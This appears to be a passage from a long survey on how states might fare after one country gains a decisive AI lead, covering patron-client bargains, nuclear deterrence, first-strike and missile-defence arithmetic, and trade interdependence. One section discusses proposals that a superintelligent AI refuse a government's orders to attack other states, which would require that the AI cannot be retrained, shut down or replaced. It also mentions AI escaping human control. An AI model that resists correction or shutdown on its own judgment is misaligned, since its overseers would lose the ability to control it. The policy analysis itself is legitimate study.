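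Soviet influence reached into Finnish politics. In 1958 Moscow withdrew its ambassador and froze trade talks because it disliked a new coalition government, which fell within months. In 1961 the Soviet Union asked for military consultations under the treaty. President Urho Kekkonen persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to postpone them, and Kekkonen's main opponent withdrew from the coming presidential election. Finnish publishers and journalists censored themselves. But the Soviets returned Porkkala in 1956, decades early, and Finland signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973.

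The Soviet Union had learned from two wars how hard occupying Finland might be, and an invasion could have driven neutral Sweden into NATO. The relationship ended when the Soviet Union dissolved, and in January 1992 Finland and Russia replaced the 1948 treaty with one between equals. Finland joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in 2023. Korea, Vietnam and Hyderabad all fell to another state when, or soon after, their patron withdrew or weakened. Finland did not, partly because it had kept its own army and no other power was ready to take over when its patron collapsed.

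### Why patrons and clients keep the bargain

David Lake treats tributary and client relationships as a bargain in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). The dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack and rules for trade, and the subordinate state accepts that it ought to obey within certain limits. For the period after 1950, Lake measured American authority over other countries by the American troops stationed there, their lack of other allies, their dependence on American trade and their currency's link to the dollar. Countries under more American authority spent less on defence, traded more and joined American-led wars more often. The United States was also more likely to come to their aid.

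Lake argues that the dominant state must show restraint, because subordinates who feel abused will stop regarding its orders as legitimate. This gives the patron a reason for restraint only if it needs willing clients. Lake's statistics also fit a less voluntary relationship, in which countries with American troops and few alternatives have little choice. Lower defence spending may show that clients trust their patron, but it also leaves them less able to resist if that trust proves mistaken, as Greek cities found after paying Athens in silver instead of supplying ships.

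Brantly Womack, a political scientist who has written mainly about China and Vietnam, argues that the larger state usually cannot impose its will without unacceptable losses, while the smaller one cannot challenge the larger state's position. Since neither can win, they have to manage the relationship. The larger state wants deference and the smaller one wants its autonomy recognized, and they can exchange these without resolving every dispute.

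Womack thinks the two sides misread each other because they pay each other unequal attention. Suppose a $20 trillion economy and a $400 billion economy trade $100 billion a year. That trade equals half a percent of the larger economy and a quarter of the smaller one. The smaller government studies every move its neighbour makes and may mistake carelessness for a plan. The larger government barely notices until the smaller one protests, and then takes the protest as defiance. Regular visits, border commissions and agreed formulas keep these errors from building up.

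China and Vietnam went through the whole cycle after 1979, when China invaded to punish Vietnam and withdrew within a month. Border clashes continued for most of the next decade, but neither government got its way by force. They restored normal relations in 1991 and settled the land border in 1999, but they still dispute islands in the South China Sea. Womack's theory covers a leader and a laggard only if the laggard can still resist strongly enough to make conquest not worthwhile. Where AI has removed that obstacle, the leader no longer has to manage the relationship, though it may do so out of habit.

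### What stops a patron from asking for more

A client depends on terms that the patron can change. Two of the limits on the patron are the cost of direct rule and competition from a rival. Suppose a government can collect 10 a year from a country, and that taking and ruling it would cost the patron 7 a year. Annexation would bring in a net 3 a year, so the patron prefers any tribute above 3. The client gets nothing if it loses its independence, so it would pay up to 10 to keep it. But if a rival patron offers the same protection for 4, the client will refuse to pay more than 4.

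| Cost of direct rule | Rival patron | Least the patron accepts | Most the client pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 3 | 10 | Tribute of 3 to 10 |
| 7 | Asks for 4 | 3 | 4 | Tribute of 3 to 4 |
| 1 | None | 9 | 10 | Tribute of 9 to 10 |
| 1 | Asks for 4 | 9 | 4 | Annexation, unless the rival would defend the client |

Competition between patrons can help a client. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt pay for the Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union financed it instead. In 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, sent most of his Soviet military advisers home and moved towards the United States, which became a major source of aid. But rivals can also fight over a client. China and Japan went to war in 1894 over influence in Korea, and much of the land fighting took place there.

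If direct rule is cheap, as in the last two rows, even a generous rival helps the client little unless it will also fight. AI could put a laggard in these rows if robots made occupation as easy as the most optimistic forecasts suggest. The table assumes that the patron cares only about revenue, but other motives can hold it back. A patron with many clients may worry that breaking its word to one will alarm the rest, though Athens drew the opposite lesson at Melos. Its own people may also object to ruling foreigners. Shared beliefs, like those Kang describes, can make annexation seem shameful or pointless, but the Ming annexed Vietnam despite them.

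### The Vassal's Wager

Some governments are already seeking patrons to gain access to AI. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes alignment with the United States or China as one of four strategies for middle powers, which have some influence but cannot match either country. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme. The Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and gained privileged access to American AI. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner and "not a vassal state", but describes alignment as a bet that the superpower will remain willing to provide access. It advises countries that choose this strategy to put the terms in writing and keep enough domestic expertise to be able to leave the arrangement.

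A written agreement would have been little help in June 2026, when the US government cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. Alignment with a patron also carries military risks. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* argues that it ties a country's military systems to the patron's priorities, and reports that Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. The patron's demands may also grow. In Reed's summary of an interview, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht warns that a dominant AI power might want a client's land, a military base or a resource, and that a client without economic leverage could do little about it.

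AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, applies this reasoning to an extreme case. It assumes that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research and that governments will not agree to prevent dangerous systems. The state with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, and the superpowers race for an overwhelming advantage. A middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it may ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the Vassal's Wager.

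A client's bet on its patron succeeds only if the patron reaches overwhelming AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rivals, and then respects the client's sovereignty. If the chances of these are 50, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each given the ones before it, the client has about a 22 percent chance of a good outcome, and it can do little to improve those odds. But a neutral middle power would also suffer from a great war or from AI that escaped human control. Those two dangers are a reason to want the race stopped, but they have little bearing on whether a middle power should take a side while the race continues.

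Taking a side matters for the other two conditions. A client's chips, money or territory may help its patron win, and a patron may treat a loyal client better than a neutral state. Hyderabad sided with the East India Company in 1798, and its troops helped defeat Mysore the following year. The Company went on to dominate India, and the Nizam's dynasty kept its throne, although it lost Berar. The British kept the princes partly because they governed cheaply and helped guard against revolt. A state with superintelligent AI might not need clients for either purpose, and Amadori and colleagues stress that its clients would have no recourse if it broke its promises.

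The argument is weaker if AI advances slowly or the lead never becomes overwhelming, because the patron would then still need its clients and a client could still change sides. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper from the same group, recommends a binding agreement among middle powers instead of the wager.

### AI that refuses to crush other states

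Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* also starts from the possibility that one country, probably the United States, ends up far ahead of everyone else. He suggests that its allies begin by keeping as much leverage as they can, mainly by securing access to the best AI, which would require a credible threat to turn to China. Late in the race, they might also demand a means of destroying American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. One reader objected to the threat to turn to China, fearing that middle powers playing both sides would cause chaos.

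In case the allies lose their leverage, Davidson also proposes that they obtain a commitment beforehand that superintelligence will refuse to help crush them. In Forethought's version, the AI could help the United States outgrow all other countries but would never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This is meant to solve the commitment problem, because the AI would refuse to carry out an attack even if a president ordered it.

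In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States would give up the option of seizing other countries, which he does not think it much wants, and could still become as rich as it liked. In return, other nations would cooperate economically and have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

He says the commitment would be hard to make binding because the US government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it with a more powerful one, or send soldiers to destroy the computers it runs on. Any one of these would restore the option of conquest. To rule them all out, the United States would have to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which Davidson thinks might seem insane to Americans. Governments also resist much smaller limits. He recalls that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic after the company refused to let its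 AI be used for legal mass surveillance.

Verification is harder still. Foreign inspectors might confirm how a company had trained a model, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects that a realistic handover would be gradual, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take back control. One reader doubted that it could happen early enough to reassure the allies and late enough to be safe, because an AI with that much power might have the wrong goals.

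An AI that followed its instructions perfectly might still protect client states less than they hoped. Its refusal to bomb a country would not stop the leading state from withholding medicines, software or spare parts until it got a base or a mine, much as Truman withheld supplies from de Gaulle. Forethought mentions a broader version, in which the AI would also guarantee other countries equal access to the best models. That would require the leading state to give up far more, and somebody would have to define "equal access" in advance.

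A weaker safeguard could still be useful if removing it took time and other countries could see it happening. Davidson wants middle powers to start by asking for published rules for the AI systems that the US government uses, and for military AI that obeys international law. If the government had to retrain its models before they would plan an invasion, and allied inspectors learned of the retraining, the target might gain a few months to arm or find another protector. Davidson advises the allies to press for these terms now, because their bargaining power will shrink as the American lead grows.

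## Nuclear weapons: what they protect and whether a technological lead could defeat them

A weak state does not have to trust a stronger one's promises if it can destroy the stronger one's cities. Before 1945 it would usually have had to defeat the stronger state's armed forces first. A nuclear missile can reach the cities while those forces are still intact, and Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosion. Fearon, in his essay in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI could make a state immensely rich and very good at conventional war but still unable to conquer a country whose nuclear weapons could survive its attack.

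### What nuclear weapons protect

Fearon's main example is North Korea, a small, poor state that he judges secure against invasion. Before the nuclear age, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Even so, the two countries have little success in coercing it.

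North Korea is an imperfect test because it has other protection. It has an alliance with China, and its conventional missiles could devastate Seoul, which is close to the border. Nobody invaded it in the half century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. No foreign army has ever conquered a state that had nuclear weapons, which also supports Fearon, but only ten states have ever built them.

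Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A serious crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each state's payoff is -100 from a nuclear war and 0 from giving in. A state that values the stake at V does better by standing firm as long as the risk of war is below V / (V + 100).

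| Stake | Worth to the leader | Worth to the laggard | Highest risk the leader accepts | Highest risk the laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the laggard's government | 5 | 80 | 4.8% | 44% |
| An uninhabited island | 5 | 2 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The laggard will accept more risk than the leader when its own survival is at stake, but not over the island, and so loses it. This calculation leaves out the size of the leader's army, which still matters because it can decide who has to make the dangerous move. If the leader has already landed on the island, the laggard must either accept the loss or start raising the risk. The contest can end in disaster because neither side knows how much risk the other will accept. Fearon expects the danger to be greatest where both sides care intensely, as they might over Taiwan or Kashmir.

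### What they leave exposed

Most disputes between states, like the one over the island, do not threaten a nuclear power's existence. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States itself. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, infer that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race will win proxy wars but will not be able to conquer its rivals' homelands. It might start such wars freely, so there could be much more fighting without much more danger of nuclear war. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

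Even a nuclear state's own territory is not completely safe. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. In June 2025 it attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones smuggled into the country. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the drone attack as evidence that deterrence is failing, because Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear reply. But neither attack threatened Russia's government or most of its nuclear weapons, so the auction would predict Russian restraint. The attacks show that a nuclear state may not use its nuclear weapons even when an attack crosses a limit it has announced.

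An ally's nuclear weapons protect less than a state's own, because the ally would have to risk its cities to defend another country's land. The United States has kept troops in Germany and South Korea partly to make that risk believable. The guarantee also gives no protection against the ally that provides it. Denmark relies on American nuclear weapons through NATO, but they could not protect it when the United States wanted Greenland. Kenya and Peru have no nuclear guarantee.

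### Whether more states would want them

A growing gap in AI would give lagging states without nuclear weapons a new reason to build them. Pakistan began its programme in 1972, weeks after India defeated it and helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, when they feared that American protection was weakening. In recent polls, about seven in ten South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, raised the subject in parliament in March 2025.

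A state seeking a nuclear weapon is in the most danger while it is building one and cannot yet use it, as Iraq and Iran discovered. AI could help the leading state notice a secret programme earlier and attack it with fewer losses. It could also make weapons easier to design, and Fearon thinks AGI might begin to spread nuclear, or at least radiological, weapons to both states and smaller groups. He hopes the United States and China would limit this together, as the Americans and Soviets once did. A nuclear weapon still requires enriched uranium or plutonium, however, and the plants that make them are hard to hide.

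The states best placed to build nuclear weapons are therefore industrial countries that already have reactors and a patron unwilling to bomb them, such as Japan and South Korea. The patron can still stop them without force, as the United States did when it made South Korea and Taiwan give up their programmes by threatening to withdraw its support. A poorer laggard such as Kenya would lack both the industry and the protection while it built its weapons. Even a successful newcomer would start with only a few weapons, which the leader might be able to find and destroy.

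### Finding and destroying every weapon

A state with a technological lead could try to get around a rival's deterrent in three ways. It could destroy the weapons before the rival launches them, intercept them after launch, or press for advantage in steps too small to justify a nuclear reply. A disarming first strike would have to destroy missiles in hardened silos, missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, and submarines that may each carry as many as 200 warheads. It would have to do so within minutes, because some states plan to launch on warning, which means firing when their sensors detect an attack and before any warhead has landed.

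*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because a strike to destroy a rival's nuclear forces was unaffordable rather than physically impossible. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead could then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon and Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, think that money would not be enough, because the attacker would never know that it had found them all.

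Submarines are hard to find even when no enemy interferes with the search. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but full coverage would take a huge number of sensors, some of them in waters that the rival controls. The rival could also jam the sensors or put out decoys.

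Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) goes further. By Fearon's account, it uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could reliably combine the sensor data such a strike requires. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to deceive. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already concluded that technologies of misdirection were winning. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that deception could take forms such as false images in a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. It notes that Russia and Ukraine already use many decoys to make each other waste ammunition.

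The argument from computer science is not conclusive. A problem can be intractable in general while most actual cases are manageable. Simple models of protein folding are intractable in general, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts most protein structures well. The comparison is imperfect because a government hiding its missiles would look for the hardest cases, and protein folding involves no such adversary. Winter-Levy thinks the tracking problem is very hard but was unsure whether he would go as far as Geist.

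Decoys and hiding places only have to leave the attacker in some doubt. Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and fifty mobile launchers, and the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the leader has a 44 percent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 percent chance against each target, there is about a one in eighteen chance that at least one survives. The chances would not be independent in practice, since a decoy that fools the leader's system once may fool it everywhere.

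*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, gives a formula for when a first strike is worth attempting. If π is the chance that it disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt, the leader must value success at more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Let D be 100 and I be 1.

| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Value of success that would justify it |
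|---|---|
| 44% | 130 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

So protection depends heavily on the last few percentage points of the attacker's chance of success, which planners cannot estimate reliably if Fearon is right about operations that nobody can rehearse. Suppose the leader's AI reports a 99 percent chance of success, but the president thinks there is an even chance that the AI has missed something and the true figure is 50 percent. The president should assume 74.5 percent, and success would have to be worth about 36 instead of 2 to justify an attack. An AI with a long record of accurate military forecasts would earn more trust, but no such record could include a full nuclear strike.

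The same paper assumes that a state with AGI would dominate its rival in every field, so that the loser could not retaliate at all. Fearon rejects this assumption.

Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on how much damage a leader would accept. One holds that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. The other, which has long influenced American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the formula, if retaliation would do a tenth of the damage, a 90 percent chance of success justifies a strike almost as readily as a 99 percent chance did before. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral barrier to a strike. That barrier held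 when the United States had an atomic monopoly and did not attack.

An attacker might also try to cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would most plausibly help with this through cyberattacks. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell them what to do if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. At best, a cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down more of the weapons.

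The outcome depends on how fast the rival can respond. Low-tech measures such as nets over roads and fake launchers take little time, but new submarines take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI compressed decades of progress into a few years, a fleet could become vulnerable before its replacement was ready. Winter-Levy warned that the laggard might not notice, because better software for analysing existing intelligence leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. An ocean full of new sensors would be far more visible. A similar opening existed for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

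### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence would help an attacker by intercepting the missiles its first strike had missed. Pimpale compares offence and defence using the cost-exchange ratio, which sets the cost of one more weapon against the cost of countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the laggard's missile still cost $1 million, the leader could afford to match every new missile.

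| Cost of an interceptor | Leader's spending for each $1 the laggard spends | Leader's bill for 300 more missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $3 billion |
| $1 million | $1 | $300 million |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $30 million |

The last row requires a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only bring the two sides level. Even tenfold may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and office work made up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require manufacturing and launch costs to drop by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there, since part of that spending is on engineers and on parts that are expensive mainly because of testing. For example, a device that satellites use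 to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

The example also assumes one interceptor for each missile. If every missile released nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, the defence would need ten interceptors per missile. At $100,000 each, these would cost $1 million, and the leader would lose its advantage. Interceptors in space can attack a missile before it releases any decoys, but they circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from a given launch site to reach the missile in time.

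The United States is trying to build such a defence, a national missile shield now called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2026 that a system roughly like the one he described would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that $743 billion of this would pay for the space-based interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. That is about $74 billion for each missile engaged. Even if costs fell tenfold, the leader would pay more than $7 billion to counter each extra missile in the salvo, far more than a missile costs.

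*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that a defense would need 1,600 or more interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile, about twice the number CBO's figures imply.

The administration puts the cost at $185 billion, which probably covers a smaller system or a shorter period. Defense One (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, told Congress that the space-based interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. Without them, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the programme will first concentrate on strikes against American leaders and on attacks by countries with few long-range missiles. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile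 defence over about seven decades, and Lamb and Grego say that no system has yet been shown to stop even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

Golden Dome remains at an early stage. Its first large-scale tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November 2026, the program's deputy director said that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing the work (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

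Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions smuggled bombs and underwater vehicles, and notes that Russia appears to have developed its nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defence. He would expect other states facing an excellent shield to turn to such weapons too. Pimpale would presumably reply that the leader could also defend against those if AI made everything cheap enough. But the leader would have to block every means of delivery, because the laggard needs only one that works.

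### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

The leader may not need to destroy or intercept any weapons if it never gives the laggard a good enough reason to fire them. Suppose it takes the laggard's independence in forty pieces, each worth 2 to the laggard, and that any nuclear threat serious enough to notice carries at least a 3 percent risk of war. By the auction formula, the laggard should accept no more than a 2 percent risk for one piece, so it gives way each time and eventually loses its independence. It can avoid this by treating the first piece as if the whole stake of 80 depended on it, which would justify a risk of up to 44 percent. But it must recognise the pattern early and convince the leader that it will not give way again.

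*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes how a leading state with advanced AI might apply this kind of pressure. It could build overwhelming conventional forces around a disputed place, carry out deniable attacks on the rival's industry and research, and use propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The main difficulty, according to the essay, is that nobody can tell in advance which step will provoke a nuclear response. Political leaders have often reacted to threats to their own position or honour, which are hard to measure.

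Fearon thinks a nuclear state can answer pressure on anything it considers vital by raising the risk of war. Winter-Levy agrees that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear states, but he allows that new methods could bypass the weapons entirely. Fearon and the online essay both accept one exception, persuasion strong enough to control a rival's leaders. Fearon considers this fanciful, and adds that if it were possible, nuclear weapons would not be among the world's five biggest problems. The essay expects AI advisers on the defending side to protect leaders from the worst of this persuasion, which would help a near rival more than a state far behind that has to rent its advisers from abroad.

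### China, Russia and the small nuclear states

The prospects vary widely among nuclear states, and arsenal size is only part of the reason. The figures below are independent estimates of military stockpiles at the start of 2025.

| State in the example | Closest present state | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | 3,700 |
| Near rival | China | 600 |
| Large nuclear laggard | Russia | 4,300 |
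| Small nuclear laggard | Pakistan | 170 |
| Small nuclear laggard | North Korea | 50 |

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, although China has far fewer warheads than Russia. China can use its own AI industry to harden its command systems, build more weapons and invent new ones. Doubt about whether a first strike would work would give China time to improve its forces, which would create more doubt. Pimpale's ratio leads to the same conclusion. If AI made the near rival's missiles as cheap as the leader's interceptors, the leader would again have to match the rival's spending dollar for dollar. China's stockpile has also been growing by about 100 warheads a year. The argument fails only if the leader can turn a head start of a few months into years of progress before China can respond.

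Russia has the largest arsenal but very little ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that the leader would outgrow Russia instead of attacking it. As American and Chinese industry expanded, Russia's oil, arms exports and diplomatic support would matter less and less, until nuclear weapons were its only means of influence. The essay compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads and no foreign army on its soil.

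The comparison with the Soviet collapse is only partly convincing. Economic weakness helped to break up the Soviet Union, but so did its republics' wish to leave and its leaders' reluctance to hold them by force. North Korea has fallen much further behind its enemies, and its government survived a famine in the 1990s. A nuclear state whose economy fell far behind the leading state's could therefore keep its borders and rulers for a long time. It would still lose its rank, and it might have to depend on a patron for medicine, software and eventually parts to maintain its missiles. The patron could then get much of what it wanted without making threats.

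According to the essay, the small nuclear states are the easiest to disarm or dominate. They have few warheads and few ways to deliver them, and they often rely on a larger neighbour, as North Korea relies on China for food and coal. A modest missile defence might also stop most of their missiles. But even against these states, the United States would need a larger lead than its present plans provide. Lamb and Grego report that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles, each with several warheads, while the system CBO priced could engage ten at once from space. A missile defence covering the United States would also not protect Seoul.

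Nuclear weapons protect a state only against enemies it can hurt, so Pakistan is in a weaker position against the United States than the table suggests. Its missiles can reach India but not America. It could threaten American bases and partners in its region, but the United States might accept that risk more readily than a threat to its own cities.

One reader of the essay objected that a government run largely by AI would fear retaliation less, because it could restore its systems from backups at dispersed sites. The author replied that the point also applies to human governments. Once robots do most of the work, a ruler needs the population less and may be more willing to risk people's lives, so an autocrat could be tempted by a smaller technological lead than a democracy would be.

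### Fear of losing the deterrent

A nuclear state may change its behaviour long before anyone can disarm it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as destroying nuclear weapons preemptively becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume a growing risk of losing its own. Pimpale expects such states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, even before the leader finishes its new defences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can also change how much risk governments take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces.

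Some of the precautions, such as building more decoys, are harmless, but others make an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving mobile launchers faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an enemy cuts off the leadership. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might adopt "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone regularly signals them not to. Russia reportedly still has a partly automatic Soviet-era system of this kind, called Perimeter. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China have both promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the other nuclear powers, especially as AI speeds up warfare and leaves less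 time to think.

The Modern War Institute essay identifies one possible benefit of this uncertainty: a government that can't locate the enemy's weapons has less reason to attack first. This benefit is weaker for a lagging state that doubts its own forces would survive. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

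In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system might have passed the warning on or fired. If such a system had a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance over ten years would be almost 10 percent. A laggard that thought the leader had a 10 percent chance of disarming it in that decade might consider the system worth having. The leader would then live with the risk of an accidental launch even if it had never intended to attack.

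## Economic interdependence as a restraint

Most states have no nuclear weapons, and the leading state could defeat them without putting its own cities at risk. Trade might still protect them. A government that depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands has a reason not to wreck either country.

The argument has three premises: the leader needs goods, workers or customers abroad; fighting or subjugating other countries would interrupt its trade with them; and the interruption would harm the leader more than fighting or subjugating them would benefit it. If all three are true, a leader that understands its own interests will not fight or subjugate its trading partners.

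Domination interrupts trade less than one might expect. Occupied France kept producing for Germany in the Second World War. Coercion disrupts trade even less. Ships kept using the Panama Canal in 2025 while Panama's government made concessions to Washington. Trade therefore gives the leading state more reason to avoid bombing a supplier than to avoid threatening one, and it does more to preserve peace than to preserve the independence of weaker states.

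### Angell and the war of 1914

The British journalist Norman Angell made the best-known version of this argument in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He held that conquest could no longer enrich a country, because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and contracts that an invading army would destroy. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, he argued, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too.

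Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910) argued that war between industrial powers would be futile, though people often remember it as saying that such a war was impossible. Angell wrote it because he feared that governments did not understand this futility. Four years later Germany was at war with Britain, its largest export customer. Angell was largely right about the losses, but the governments of 1914 fought over security and alliances, and many of their leaders expected a short war. The prospect of lost trade restrains a government only if the government foresees the loss and cares about it more than about whatever else is at stake.

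### The trade that governments expect

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in 1996, and at length in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), that governments give more weight to the trade they expect than to their current trade. A country that depends heavily on imports has much to lose from war while it expects the imports to continue. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize what it needs.

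In a simplified model, a state gains B if trade stays open and loses C if others cut it off after its economy depends on them. If it thinks trade will continue with probability q, it values peace at qB − (1 − q)C.

| State | B | C | Value of peace if q is 90% | Value of peace if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly dependent | 5 | 10 | 3.5 | −5.5 |
| Heavily dependent | 20 | 40 | 14 | −22 |

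If war is worth −10 to both states, the lightly dependent one never has a reason to fight. The heavily dependent one is the more peaceful of the two while it trusts its suppliers, but it goes to war when it stops trusting them. Japan fits this pattern well, since it bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States before the embargo of 1941. Germany in 1914 is a weaker example because its trade was still growing. Copeland therefore relies on evidence that its leaders feared losing markets and raw materials later, but many historians think they worried more about the Russian army.

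Copeland's reasoning implies that export controls can weaken a restraint on the near rival. Since November 2024 the US government has largely stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so China would now lose less if a war destroyed TSMC's factories. The January 2026 rule that lets some American chips into China has the opposite effect, because it gives China more to lose.

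### Dependence as a weapon

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use trade networks against each other, a practice they called weaponised interdependence. Many networks grow around a few hubs, because new users join where the others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the messages that most banks use to arrange international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure, and suspended some of them again in 2018 under American pressure, although the European Union objected.

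According to the historian Nicholas Lambert, the British Admiralty planned to collapse the German economy through Britain's hold on shipping, insurance and finance. The government began to carry out the plan in August 1914 but soon retreated, because it was hurting British business and angering the United States. Economic interdependence limited Britain's economic warfare, although it had not prevented the war.

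Farrell and Newman's work implies that trade with the leader can leave a laggard open to coercion. Two countries that need each other equally both have a reason for restraint. But if the leader could replace the laggard as a trading partner within months, while the laggard would need decades to replace the leader, their trade mostly gives the leader an easy way to punish the laggard.

### Who depends on whom in AI

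AI production runs through several countries, and each of them depends on others.

| Supplier | What it supplies | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips | American light sources and patents, German mirrors |
| Taiwan | Almost all leading AI chips | Dutch machines, American chip designs |
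| South Korea and Japan | Fast memory, wafers, materials, production equipment | American processors, AI models and cloud services |
| China | Most of the world's refined rare earths and the magnets made from them | Advanced chips and the machines to make them |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, cloud computing, the best AI models | All of the above |

The United States also needs foreign customers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that American companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies approved by the government (quoted in Willison, 2026).

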